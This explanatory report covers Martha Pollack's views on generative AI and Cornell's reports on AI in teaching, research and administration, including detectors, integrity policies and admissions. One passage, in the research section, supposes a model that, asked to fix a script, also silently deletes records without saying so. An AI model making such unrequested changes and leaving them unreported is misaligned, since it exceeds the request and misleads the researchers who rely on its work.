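# Martha Pollack and Cornell University's response to generative AI

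## Who is Martha Pollack, and what have they said about AI in universities?

Martha Pollack is an American computer scientist who was president of Cornell University, in Ithaca, New York, from April 2017 to the end of June 2024. She had a research career in AI before moving into university leadership. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request, reached the classroom during her last year and a half as president. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT.

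Pollack studied linguistics at Dartmouth College, graduating in 1979, and earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1986. Pollack's thesis dealt with how a question-answering program might work out the plan behind a question. For example, someone who asks when the next train leaves probably means to catch it, and a helpful answer takes that into account. Pollack then worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, and later at the universities of Pittsburgh and Michigan. Pollack's research covered planning (getting a program to choose and order actions towards a goal), natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) and assistive technology (software that recognises what people with memory problems are doing so that it can help them).

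Pollack was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society in the field, in 2009 and 2010, and was provost, or chief academic officer, at Michigan from 2013 to 2017. The biography in the University of Michigan Center for Academic Innovation's *Innovation Insights* (2025) also lists a seat on the board of IBM, which sells AI systems to businesses. The seat is a possible conflict of interest when Pollack urges universities to adopt AI, though nothing in the coverage suggests that it shaped the advice.

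### From ChatGPT to Cornell's three reports

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and training adjusts the model when its predictions miss. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To answer a request, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again, often hundreds of times. Because a plausible continuation can be false, these systems produce hallucinations, which are false statements or invented sources presented as fact.

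Generative AI raised a problem of academic integrity for universities, because a program that could explain a reading could also write the essay about it. Academic integrity means a university's rules on honest work, including those on plagiarism and unauthorised help. The timing was also poor, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, months after Cornell's teachers had announced their integrity policies for the term, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Professors Reexamine Academic Policies Amid Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2023).

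Cornell's administration set up a committee on generative AI in teaching in spring 2023, Inside Higher Ed reported, and the committee published "Generative Artificial Intelligence for Education and Pedagogy" (the teaching report) later that year. A task force published "Generative AI in Academic Research" (the research report) on 15 December, according to Mowreader's *Best Practices for Using, Teaching Generative AI in Research* (2024). Another task force, with more than 30 members from across the university, completed "Generative AI in Administration" (the administration report) on 5 January 2024, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Task Force Recommends Using Artificial Intelligence in Admissions* (2024). No coverage names Pollack as an author of any of the three.

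On 9 May 2024, during a school year of campus protests over the war in Gaza, Pollack announced the decision to retire (WAMC, *Cornell University president announces retirement*, 2024). Pollack left at the end of June.

### Pollack's remarks as president

Pollack's earliest reported comment on ChatGPT dates from February 2023, when a staff member raised a concern about students using it during questions at the president's annual address to staff. Pollack answered that the technology could assist learning, "like calculators". *Pollack Touches on Bonuses, Free Speech and AI in Annual Address*, in the conservative student paper The Cornell Review, quotes only those two words of the reply. The reporter describes Pollack as having "dismissed" the concern. The other student paper, The Cornell Daily Sun, left the exchange out of its report on the speech, *Pres. Martha Pollack Praises University Achievements,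 Staff in Annual Address* (2023), so neither article records any qualification Pollack may have attached to the comparison.

Three months later, Pollack gave a fuller answer in *Sun Exclusive*, an end-of-year interview with The Cornell Daily Sun that also touched on AI in admissions. Pollack said that after ChatGPT appeared, a number of teachers rewrote their definitions of plagiarism to include passing off "machines' words" as well as copying another person's. Pollack did not announce a rule for the whole university.

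Asked whether a student could let ChatGPT write the first draft of a paper, Pollack replied, "I would ask the faculty member." She said some teachers would want students to practise building on a machine's draft, because that was "going to happen in the real world". In other courses "the whole point" was to teach the fundamentals, and a machine's draft would defeat that purpose.

By that autumn, Cornell's teachers were already using this freedom in opposite ways. Magnus Fiskesjö, an anthropologist, told The Cornell Daily Sun that take-home papers no longer seemed possible because there was no way to tell a student's writing from a machine's. Peter Katzenstein, who had taught government at Cornell for fifty years, set some assignments that required original writing and others that required students to work with a chatbot. The teaching report also let instructors choose whether to prohibit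 generative AI, allow it with attribution or encourage it.

### Does the calculator comparison hold?

A calculator carries out an operation the student has already chosen. The student still has to read the problem, see that it calls for division, and judge whether the answer makes sense. A large language model can turn the wording of an assignment into a finished essay without the student making any such decisions. If students mainly used it that way, the comparison with a calculator would fail completely.

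Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues interviewed 26 undergraduates and 11 educators at two UK universities between December 2023 and February 2024 for *The New Calculator?* (2025). The interviews averaged 40 minutes and covered what people used generative AI for, how much they trusted it, and what they thought counted as cheating.

Most of the uses the students described went beyond what a calculator does but stopped short of having the tools write their work for them. Sixteen of the 26 students used the tools to summarise information. Fifteen used them to structure their work, for instance by asking for an essay outline with headings and key points, and nine used them to correct or polish their prose. Ten asked for explanations of theories and readings. Fourteen said that the tools should help with work but not do all of it, and 13 said that it would be wrong to paste in the output without any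 input of one's own.

Using AI even for an outline goes further than using a calculator, because teachers assign essays in large part so that students practice deciding what to argue and in what order. Nine students feared losing skills they already had, most often critical thinking, and six feared never developing skills they would need later. Nine of the 11 educators shared the worry.

AI tools are also less reliable than a calculator, which can be trusted with the sum a student types in. Eleven of the 26 students named invented information as a limitation of the tools, and one had received a couple of official-sounding theories from ChatGPT that did not exist in the literature. Half of the students checked answers against other sources. Six said they relied on their own knowledge of a subject to judge the output, which is difficult when they are using the tool to learn something new.

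The study cannot show how often students hand in work written entirely by a machine. The 26 participants were volunteers, and 21 came from humanities subjects. They were describing their own conduct to researchers, and seven said they feared being accused of plagiarism. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft, which develops generative AI tools, as the paper acknowledges. The interviews took place nearly three years ago, and the models have improved enormously since. That improvement probably weakens the calculator comparison further, because students have less reason to step in when the whole answer is good.

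The comparison with calculators holds only as a rule about teaching. Schools ban calculators from arithmetic tests but allow them in later courses where arithmetic is no longer the point. Pollack's May 2023 answer about first drafts follows the same reasoning, and it is a better guide than the two words from February.

It does depend on teachers telling students what the rule is. Of the students Simkute and colleagues interviewed, 17 found their university's position unclear, and nine said their teachers did not discuss the subject openly. Seven of the educators avoided discussing it openly even with each other. One educator said that one colleague gave such essays zero while another had no objection. Cornell's teachers may well have been clearer, but a student taking several courses there could still face several different rules.

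### The Dartmouth talk of April 2025

Few remarks by Pollack on generative AI are reported from the rest of the presidency, apart from a statement on Empire AI, New York State's shared computing project for researchers. The fullest account of Pollack's views comes from a conversation at Dartmouth on 21 April 2025, nearly ten months after Pollack left office, which the college recorded as Dartmouth's *AI and the Mission of Higher Education* (2025). Pollack spoke as a visiting fellow, and Philip Hanlon, a former president of Dartmouth and Pollack's predecessor as provost at Michigan, led the conversation before an audience of about 60. The views Pollack expressed there were not Cornell policy.

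Universities should embrace AI, Pollack argued, as a way of winning back public trust. The student newspaper's report, The Dartmouth's *Former Cornell president Martha Pollack ’79 urges universities to embrace artificial intelligence*, set out a framework in three parts:

- **AI literacy.** Students should learn to use AI well and also "when not to use it".
- **Classroom practice.** Teachers should work AI into their courses. Pollack's examples were law professors who have chatbots simulate a jury's reactions, and teachers who use large language models to generate feedback. Changing how people teach, Pollack conceded, is "really hard but necessary".
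- **Institutional efficiency.** Universities should use AI to run themselves more cheaply.

The last of these reflected a worry about price. Pollack said that if an AI education costs 50 cents and a Dartmouth education costs $50, the university risks pricing itself out of the market. The figures were illustrative, not estimates. The argument is that students accept high fees partly because nothing much cheaper does the same job, and a good enough AI tutor could change that.

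Pollack responded to the prospect of cheap AI tutors by emphasizing human company. "We're social animals," Pollack said, adding that people go to a bar for the other people, not the beer, and that the same is true of a campus. Pollack thought automation might take some work off teachers, but that the relationship between student and professor would stay central.

The two arguments are in tension. If a university can offer contact with teachers and a chatbot cannot, that contact should be the last thing the university cuts. But Pollack had said in the interview with The Cornell Daily Sun two years earlier, when Cornell was raising undergraduate tuition by 4.4 per cent, that "world-class faculty are expensive". Savings from AI would therefore have to come mostly from other parts of the budget, and the reports of the talk do not record Pollack saying which.

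Students also may not seek out human contact. In interviews by Simkute and colleagues, students valued the emotional support that a teacher can give, and four doubted that AI could replace it. Yet nine admitted that they were more likely to turn to ChatGPT before approaching a teacher, in large part because a chatbot answers during the holidays and needs no appointment. A university that wants to sell human contact may have to build it into courses, because students will often choose the quicker answer when left to themselves.

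It is also doubtful that embracing AI would restore trust. Rogelberg (2026) reported that students at the University of Arizona's graduation ceremony in May 2026 jeered Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for telling them that AI would inevitably shape the world. Yet a Lumina Foundation and Gallup study that year found that 57 per cent of US college students used AI in their coursework every week. Students seem to resent being told that they have no choice about AI, and Pollack's advice to teach them when not to use it at least gives them one.

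Pollack's greatest worry about AI was surveillance by authoritarian governments. "That's what keeps me up at night," Pollack said. The Dartmouth also quoted Pollack as saying "AI brings the emperor closer," apparently a reference to the Chinese proverb "heaven is high and the emperor is far away." Distance used to protect people because a ruler needed officials to watch them, and there were never enough officials. Machine learning can sort through more camera footage and messages than any staff could.

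This fear is about what people in power might do with AI that works as intended. In her reported remarks, Pollack does not discuss loss of control over AI or human extinction, so her views on those risks cannot be inferred from them.

Pollack closed the talk by calling on universities, and above all their teachers, to lead the discussion of AI's ethical and cultural consequences. She described this as "the moment for the humanities to shine" and asked what it means to be human, or humane. She said the work would require "deep, rigorous thought, not just critique".

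Pollack returned to the subject on 13 November 2025, on a panel at the University of Michigan. According to *Time for Reinvention*, from the university's Center for Academic Innovation, Pollack read out a passage in which Socrates worries that writing will damage memory, and compared this to current anxieties about AI in education. Pollack said AI would "impact, but not obviate" the need for universities. This argument has the same weakness as the calculator comparison. Socrates was partly right, because people did stop memorising long poems once they could write them down, though the gain was worth the loss. Whether that will also be true of AI depends on which skills students give up, and the precedent of writing cannot settle that.

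### "Stochastic parrots" and the proofs of 2026

In the Dartmouth talk, Pollack said of the new systems, "These things are just stochastic parrots, and yet, they're astonishingly good at it." That remark has become harder to defend than the others she made there.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. On this view, a language model strings words together according to how often they occurred together in its training text, without reference to their meaning, much as a parrot can repeat a sentence without understanding it.

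Pollack used the phrase while warning against easy comparisons between AI and the human mind, and cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. "What really changed was scale," Pollack said. The Dartmouth attributed to Pollack a line about no longer looking for "simple ways to think about the contents of minds". It matches a sentence in Sutton's essay almost word for word, so Pollack was probably quoting. Sutton's argument counts against the approach in Pollack's own thesis, which tried to model the intentions behind a question.

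Nineteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

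No system could have parroted that proof, because nobody had written one. Fluency would not have helped either, since Lean rejects any step that does not follow from the previous ones. If "stochastic parrot" means a machine that can only repeat or reshuffle what people have already said, the description is wrong. It is also incomplete, because developers now train these models on whether their answers in mathematics and programming are correct, as well as on predicting text.

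The proof doesn't show whether a model attaches any meaning to its words, because a proof checker tests only whether an argument is valid, and a system that understands nothing could in principle produce a valid argument. Pollack's sentence has held up better than the bare slogan because of its second half, though the word "just" is now dated.

Bender draws the opposite lesson for universities. In *Chatbots Are Antithetical to Learning*, Bender (2025) accused administrators and some teachers of repeating the advertising of companies desperate to recover their investments, and denied that any real scientific breakthrough lay behind the enthusiasm. That denial is hard to maintain after the proofs of 2026, but the objection in the title does not depend on it. A student who hands in a machine's proof has not learned to prove anything, however good the proof, and four of the British students said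 much the same about overusing the tools. Pollack would agree about that student, but she and Bender disagree about whether a teacher can distinguish the uses that help from those that replace the work, and then get a class to observe the distinction.

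## What did Cornell advise its teachers?

Cornell's administration formed a committee to write the teaching report. The committee's goals were to determine whether AI tools were practical in education and how they affected learning, weigh the ethics of using them in class, and identify good practice. This account is based on published coverage of the report, mainly by Inside Higher Ed, not the report itself.

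The committee made three recommendations. Teachers should rethink what they want students to learn, giving priority to critical thinking and to skills for careers in which many students would soon use generative AI. They should explain the tools' flaws so that students check the output. They should also state a policy on AI for their classes and assignments, covering when students may use it, which uses breach academic integrity, how to credit the tool and how to verify its output.

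### Prohibit, allow with attribution, or encourage

Banning AI suits assignments meant to build a skill, such as problem sets and research essays. A student who has a chatbot do a problem set gets the answers without the practice. The committee suggested that teachers who ban AI explain why unaided work matters and tie assignments closely to class content. They could also switch to oral exams, timed written exams or essays written in class.

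The committee told teachers to consider students with disabilities and English language learners before making that switch. A student with dyslexia may need extra time, and a student still learning English may know the material well but write slowly. Both can spend another evening on an essay at home without asking permission, but in an exam room they depend on the accommodations the university grants.

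Inside Higher Ed groups the two permissive policies as responsible use. In support of both, the committee argued that students will probably use these tools after they graduate, and that a university should teach them to do so ethically. It also thought that AI could support students with disabilities, particularly those who have difficulty with cognitive processing. A ban can therefore take a helpful tool away from these students, and can also put them at a disadvantage if the teacher replaces the essay with a timed exam.

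For writing, the committee suggested guided use of AI to plan, outline, edit and get individual feedback. In technical courses, students could use AI to generate code for analysing and charting data. Programming students could have AI check or explain their code, but the committee wanted them to treat AI as a tutor. Students who let it write all their code might never learn to produce working code that they can update.

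Requiring attribution makes most sense where a teacher is still grading the student's own argument and needs to know how much help the student had, but it depends on students' honesty. Encouraging AI use suits courses that teach students to work with the tools, such as data analysis. It also carries the greatest risk that students skip the basics, and it favours those who can pay for better models.

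### One research essay under each policy

Suppose a history teacher sets a 2,500-word essay, due in three weeks, on why New York State built the Erie Canal.

If the teacher prohibits AI, the safest course is to replace the essay with one that students write in class, using documents they have already read. The teacher then knows who wrote it. But students don't search for sources, change their minds halfway through or rewrite a bad page, and a research essay is largely meant to teach those things. The teacher could instead keep the take-home essay and question each student about it for ten minutes. That takes five hours for a class of 30 and 50 hours for a class of 300.

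If the teacher allows AI with attribution, a student might ask a chatbot for an outline and for comments on a draft, then add a note saying so. The note has to be specific, because "I used ChatGPT" could mean it corrected the commas or supplied the thesis. The student also has to confirm that every book and article cited exists. A student can leave out the note, and even an honest one may worry that admitting to help will lower the grade.

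If the teacher encourages AI, students might start with a chatbot's essay on the canal, check it against letters and official records from the period, and hand in a corrected version with an account of their changes. This is good training in judging sources. However, students who know little about the canal will have trouble spotting the essay's errors, and they never have to build an argument from scratch. The exercise has become harder to set since 2023 because newer models make fewer obvious mistakes.

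### Why the committee advised against AI detectors

An AI detector estimates from statistical patterns whether AI wrote a text. The committee discouraged teachers from using detectors to find integrity violations, because false accusations would be unfair and damage trust between teachers and students. Cornell's Center for Teaching Innovation gave teachers the same advice at webinars in August 2023. "Please avoid detection tools," said Kim Benowski, an instructional designer there. The Center presented a Cornell study that found that people could easily get around detectors and that the programs sometimes flagged original work, The Cornell Daily Sun reported.

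Even a detector with a small error rate can harm honest students. Suppose 400 students hand in an essay and 40 of them had AI write it. If the detector catches 80 per cent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones, it would flag 32 AI essays and about 7 honest ones.

- It flags 32 of the 40 AI essays (40 × 0.80).
- It also flags about 7 of the 360 honest essays (360 × 0.02).
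- About 7 of the 39 accused students, or 18 per cent, did nothing wrong.

If the course has five essays and the errors are independent, the chance that an honest student is falsely flagged at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. About 35 honest students would face an accusation by the end of term. The share of flags that are false also rises as fewer students use AI. If only 8 of the 400 had used it, the detector would correctly flag about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 8 innocent students.

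The errors probably affect some students more than others. A Brown University committee reviewed the research and found significant bias against non-native English speakers (*Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations*, 2026). A likely reason is that detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more common vocabulary. A teacher who keeps take-home essays to spare these students a timed exam could expose them to false accusations by using a detector.

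A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a probability, so the teacher has no evidence to check and the student has nothing specific to answer. A detector also can't distinguish a student who had AI fix the grammar from one who had it write the essay, which matters if the course allows the first and forbids the second.

Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor in 2026 that newer detectors are better at finding AI text, but that other services now rewrite such text to look human. Universities have mostly stayed with Cornell's view of detectors. Seven of the 13 universities in Brown's comparison group advised against detectors or declined to endorse them, and none recommended them.

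The committee also discouraged teachers from using generative AI to assess students. Inside Higher Ed doesn't report its reasons, but there are good ones. A teacher should be able to explain a grade, and the reasons a model gives for a score may not be what produced it. Pasting student work into a commercial chatbot can also break US law on student privacy. AI feedback on a draft is less risky than an AI grade because the student can ignore bad advice. Pollack later gave AI feedback as an example of good classroom practice.

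### How Cornell's teachers reacted in 2023

Cornell left the choice to teachers, as Pollack also favoured, so it did not have to settle a disagreement among them. The anthropologist Magnus Fiskesjö gave up take-home papers even though he thought most students were honest. He also distrusted the tools, citing two cases in which ChatGPT invented articles from The Guardian and misled a researcher and a student.

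Matthew Evangelista, a professor of government, resented that Cornell had to spend resources coping with a product that private companies had built and that nobody at the university had "needed or wanted". Evangelista wrote that the teaching centre's staff could instead have been working on improvements that teachers valued.

Peter Katzenstein, in the same department, did not share this resentment. He said of the diversion of resources, "I regard this as natural," and argued that assuming all students will cheat helps nobody. Katzenstein was right that universities have absorbed new technologies before, but that doesn't answer Evangelista's complaint about who bears the burden. Two years later, part of that complaint had reached an official committee of 18 professors appointed by the provost. Writing as its co-chair, Sengers (2025) said in *We Must Expand the Timeline of AI in Higher Education*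 that Cornell need not be "simply a passive recipient of new technologies".

Students disagreed too. Oswaldo Grajeda, whose professor had replaced take-home essays with in-class ones, missed having time to think and analyse in a dorm room, though Grajeda also wanted students to use less AI. Beatrice Perron-Roy, then in her first year, thought the change was fair because students learn nothing from an essay that a chatbot writes.

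### How Cornell compared with 116 other universities

Cornell's advice was fairly typical. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024), McDonald, Johri and colleagues collected public guidance from 116 leading US research universities in October and November 2023. Of these universities, 63 per cent encouraged using generative AI, and 41 per cent gave detailed guidance for using it in the classroom. Thirty-seven per cent offered teachers a three-way choice much like Cornell's. Forty-four per cent discouraged the use of AI detectors, while 23 per cent gave guidance on using them.

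The figure of 63 per cent overstates the universities' enthusiasm for AI. The researchers counted a university as encouraging AI if it gave teachers plenty of guidance, which could include sample syllabus statements or advice on ethics, and did not discourage AI use. By that standard, Cornell would probably count as encouraging AI even though one of its three policies is a ban. More than half of the universities also advised teachers on designing assignments that deter students from using AI.

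McDonald and colleagues warned that this guidance could become a burden. Universities were asking teachers to redesign courses, test their assignments on chatbots and read students' accounts of how they had used AI. The researchers found no reference to research showing that any of these practices worked. They expected the guidance to create more work for everyone and perhaps reduce trust.

The warning applies to Cornell, whose committee asked teachers to reconsider their goals, teach the flaws of a fast-changing technology and write detailed policies. Even a ban, which seems to require the least work, is hard to enforce, because teachers who have given up detectors have to redesign their assignments. Those without time to do that can only trust their students to follow the ban.

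### How has the advice held up?

In autumn 2025, The Cornell Daily Sun asked four Cornell professors about their AI policies for its article *‘AI Won’t Replace the University’*. Jan Burzlaff, who teaches Jewish studies, banned AI from the writing in a course on the Holocaust but planned a major assignment for a related course the following spring in which students would have AI tools analyse survivors' testimonies and then criticise the results. That one teacher needed opposite rules for two related courses is strong support for letting teachers decide course by course.

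The other three relied on exams. Hadas Ritz, an engineer, let students use any source for homework, including ChatGPT, as long as they cited it, because students who skipped the practice would do badly on the in-person exams. Jessica Ratcliff, a historian of science, planned fewer papers and more in-class exams in large lecture courses. So did Daniel Susser, who studies information ethics and thought it "impossible to police AI use". Susser had found the university's three models useful for planning courses, but chose to keep AI out as far as possible. Four professors chosen by a newspaper are not a representative sample, but their choices suggest that the committee's range of policies mattered less in practice than whether students did the graded work under supervision.

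There is good evidence that unsupervised work has become a poor measure of what students know. Chirikov examined grades for more than 500,000 students at a large Texas research university between 2018 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026). In courses where AI could do much of the assessed work, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, or 30 per cent, from its 2022 level. The rise was concentrated in writing and coding that students did at home, which suggests that AI caused it rather than more lenient grading overall. Even so, Chirikov opposed a wholesale return to exams, because a short test cannot measure sustained work and teachers may stop teaching what they no longer test. The Brown committee suggested having students do key parts of a larger project in class, so that a teacher can watch an essay develop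 without requiring students to write it in one sitting.

Students' use of generative AI has grown quickly. HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* found that 94 per cent of the British students surveyed used it to help with assessed work. The share who put AI-generated text directly into that work rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2026. In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found that 36 per cent of students used AI daily or weekly for writing papers, although 53 per cent said their school discouraged or prohibited AI.

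Those figures don't measure cheating, since many teachers now allow or require AI. Chirikov and colleagues, including researchers at Cornell, tried to measure it by surveying more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024, using an indirect method that made it easier to admit to misconduct. Kapoor reported that at least 9 per cent of AI users had cheated with it. The rate was 26 per cent among daily users and 7 per cent among monthly users. Chirikov said the survey already felt like it came "from a past life", and called the estimate conservative because it counted only students who recognised that they had broken the rules.

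Clear rules might reduce that confusion. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) surveyed students at a selective US college. They intended to use AI less under stricter policies, but many may not have known what the policies were. The findings support the committee's advice to state a policy, though students' intentions are weaker evidence than their behaviour would be.

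Many teachers never state an AI policy. The Brown committee had a language model sort almost 3,000 of the university's syllabi and found a policy in only a quarter of courses in 2023–24 and a third in 2024–25. More than three-quarters of the Brown teachers who answered the committee's questions in October 2025 said they had one. The committee thought that teachers with settled views on AI were more likely to reply, and that policies had probably become more common since the syllabi it reviewed. Cornell's figures could be higher or lower. Either way, any system that leaves the rules to teachers needs a default for when they say nothing, and Inside Higher Ed mentions none in Cornell's advice.

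The Brown committee proposed a default rule in July 2026. Students would treat help from AI as they would treat help from a person, unless a department or teacher set a different rule. They could have AI quiz them or point out confusing passages in a paper, but not solve a take-home exam. The committee also thought most people would object if a professor elsewhere wrote a custom outline for a student's paper, so the canal student's AI outline might break Brown's rule. Cornell's committee had listed outlining among the responsible uses. Brown's rule seems better for a course that teaches students to construct an argument, but a chemistry student may lose little by getting help with an outline.

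Brown has not adopted the default. Its provost, Francis Doyle, opened it to consultation. He said in an interview that Brown University (2026) published in August that teachers had "full agency" over their policies. The university gave them sample syllabus statements instead, which is close to what Cornell did in 2023.

The Brown committee described the three-way choice at Cornell and elsewhere as early guidance, and pointed to newer scales that specify which tasks within an assignment a student may give to AI. Some Cornell teachers are now working at that level of detail. This year, 33 instructors are experimenting with AI in teaching through a Cornell fellowship, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Cornell professors test AI teaching tools while protecting hands-on learning* (2026). Suélia Fleury Rosa, who teaches biomedical engineering, is designing assignments that students begin without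 AI, before using it and showing whether its answers are mathematically and physiologically reasonable. Rosa said that preparing classes takes far more time than it did 30 years ago, partly because teachers have to test prompts and anticipate what will go wrong.

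## What did Cornell advise its researchers and administrators?

The task force behind the research report could welcome uses of generative AI that a teacher might forbid, because readers of a scientific paper mostly care whether it is right, while teachers care how a student wrote an essay. Somebody still had to check the results.

According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *The Future of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, the task force saw uses for generative AI at every stage of a project, including planning and organising a study, collecting data, publishing the findings and raising money. A researcher might use a model to summarise a large amount of data, combine information from several sources or make a draft clearer.

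The task force proposed that researchers have a duty to use discretion in choosing AI tools and the data they enter into them, verify what the tools produce, disclose their use, and take responsibility for meeting these standards. The report's subtitle, "Perspectives and Cultural Norms", suggests that the task force meant these as professional standards rather than rules with penalties.

### One literature review under the four duties

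Suppose a sociologist wants a language model to draft a literature review on how eviction affects children's schooling. The sociologist's folder holds 60 published papers, a manuscript that a journal has sent for confidential review, and transcripts of interviews with evicted families.

Cornell's report appears to warn researchers not to assume that generative AI tools are private or secure, and that entering confidential data may break a law or a contract. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academic Research* (2025), a study by Johri, Ganguly and colleagues of guidance from 30 US universities, quotes the warning. Published papers pose little risk to anyone's privacy, but manuscripts and transcripts should not go into a public chatbot.

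Verification takes the most time. If the draft cites 40 papers, the sociologist has to open each one, confirm that it exists and check that it supports the sentence citing it. At ten minutes a paper, this takes nearly seven hours. Omissions are harder to catch, because only researchers who already know the field, and so need the least help, will notice that an important study is missing.

The sociologist discloses the model's part in a note on which tool drafted the review and what it did. Journals have different rules on this, and one university in the study by Johri and colleagues advised also giving the specific model and the dates of use. The model and dates matter because developers often change their models, so the same prompt may produce a different review a month later.

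Responsibility means that the sociologist, not the model, is accountable if the draft reverses a study's finding and nobody notices. The Cornell Daily Sun describes this as every researcher's duty, so a co-author who never used the chatbot also has reason to ask where the section came from.

### What the duties would catch

On 13 February 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published an article about sperm stem cells. Its figures contained misspelled labels, nonsensical diagrams and a rat with impossible anatomy. Readers pointed out within a day that AI had made the figures, and the journal retracted the article within three days. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, the university's graduate campus in New York City, called the material "garbage produced by the AI".

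Verification would have stopped that article, since anyone who looked closely at the figures could see that they were wrong. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, because labeling a nonsensical diagram honestly does not correct it.

Most errors are harder to spot than the rat. Grimmelmann also worried about the routine parts of a paper, such as the background, literature review and abstract, where a false statement can look reasonable at first glance. Allison Koenecke, who teaches information science at Cornell, warned that generative AI can repeat stereotypes as well as errors. The sociologist would catch a stereotype that none of the cited papers supports, but a biased choice of papers could pass every check because each citation would be accurate.

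David Mimno, another information scientist at Cornell, worried that researchers would think a tool had done only what they asked when it had also made other changes to their code or data. For example, a model asked to fix an error in a script might also delete every record with a missing value. The script runs and the results look cleaner, so the researcher has no obvious reason to look again. Researchers who verify the work will catch this only if they compare the two versions of the script or run the new one on data with a known answer.

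None of the duties would stop a researcher from using AI to invent a dataset, because someone willing to do that will also leave out the disclosure. Tools for detecting fraudulent data were not very accurate in 2024, much like the AI detectors that Cornell told its teachers to avoid. Other scientists can ask for the raw data or repeat the experiment, but repeating it may take months.

Mimno said that "we have to trust each other" not to make things up, and pointed out that much of academic life, including peer review, runs on volunteer labour. Generative AI worsens an existing strain on peer review by letting people produce plausible papers much faster without adding any volunteers to read them. The duties Cornell set for researchers protect against carelessness, which is probably more common than fraud, but other people still have to catch dishonest researchers.

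### How Cornell's research advice compared

Johri and colleagues searched for public guidance on generative AI in research at the 146 US universities with the highest level of research activity. In July and August 2024, they found 30 sets of guidelines that met their criteria, including Cornell's. They cite a 2023 *Nature* survey in which 30 per cent of 1,600 scientists said they had already used generative AI to write papers, review literature or prepare grant applications.

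Cornell's four duties were fairly typical of the 30 universities. Twenty-six warned researchers about what they entered into the tools, 27 warned them about the output, 23 gave advice on disclosure, and 20 said who would be accountable. Only two disallowed generative AI in research. Johri and colleagues called Cornell's document one of the most comprehensive, partly because it went through research stage by stage and covered the handling of data and human subjects.

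They also criticised the guidance as a whole for putting the burden on individual researchers, and that criticism applies to Cornell too. A historian who follows the duty of discretion has to judge a tool's security from terms and conditions written by lawyers, and many developers disclose little about how they train their models. Only seven of the 30 universities both named a responsible person and advised researchers on how to discuss proper use with their teams. Another passage, apparently Cornell's, called for outreach to tell researchers which central offices could help them.

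Outreach is useful, but a university can lighten the burden more directly by vetting the tools itself.

### Safe tools for the staff

Cornell's administrative task force finished its report three weeks after the research report came out. A central recommendation was that Cornell provide AI platforms and sandboxes, which are closed environments for trying out software. The task force argued that if the university didn't offer safe and broad access to AI, people would probably find their own tools, some of which could put Cornell's data at risk.

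The argument is persuasive because a ban would be hard to enforce. An employee who wants to shorten a long email thread can paste it into a free chatbot on a phone without the university knowing. Staff will keep doing this unless the official tool is nearly as good as the free one. But Johri and colleagues warn that entering sensitive data can be risky even when a university has a licence.

The Cornell Daily Sun reported that the task force sorted the tools into three categories. Embedded AI is a feature of software the university already uses, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or the assistant in Zoom. General-purpose large language models, such as ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, can draft documents and help with code. A generative AI platform, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, lets the university build its own applications, to analyse contracts or evaluate transfer students' credits, for example.

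These categories differ in how much control Cornell has. With an embedded feature, the vendor largely decides what the tool does, and Cornell can do little more than switch it on or off. On a platform, Cornell can choose the data and test the results, but it has to pay people to do so.

To limit discrimination and breaches of privacy, the task force recommended testing systems, consulting a range of people, preparing contingency plans and telling the public when AI contributes to important decisions. It also called for staff training and a way to report poor results. For a tool that evaluates transfer credits, a sensible test would compare its decisions with those of experienced staff and report the results separately for each type of college. Without that separation, a tool that undervalued community college courses could look accurate on average. The coverage does not specify how much error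 the task force would have accepted.

The task force wanted AI to support employees, not replace them, and suggested that "removing drudgery" would make the workforce more effective and innovative. It also wanted the benefits to reach all employees. But if a tool halves the time a task takes, the university can either get more done with the same staff or the same amount done with fewer. The coverage mentions no promise to protect jobs. It is hard to see how universities could make the savings Pollack later urged without employing fewer people.

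### Would AI decide who gets into Cornell?

Reviewing applications was the most contentious use on the task force's list. Cornell receives about 70,000 undergraduate applications a year, according to The Cornell Review's *In wake of affirmative action end, admissions task force releases report*. The administrative task force saw significant potential for AI to supplement human evaluation of undergraduate and graduate applications, and thought applicants might get faster answers. It wanted an economic analysis first, because Cornell would have to buy or build a system.

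The Cornell Daily Sun interviewed Pollack in May 2023 and paraphrased her as saying that admissions staff would not use AI to make decisions, but that the university was looking at how machine learning could complement the process.

In November 2022, Pollack appointed a panel to review undergraduate admissions. In September 2023, its 15 members recommended using data science to estimate financial aid, find high schools that rarely sent applicants to Cornell, and help staff decide how to spend their time. The panel said software could also search essays and recommendation letters for qualities that Cornell values. But it wrote that such tools were "not suitable for recommending or predicting admissions decisions", which it left to human staff alone, The Cornell Daily Sun (2023) reported.

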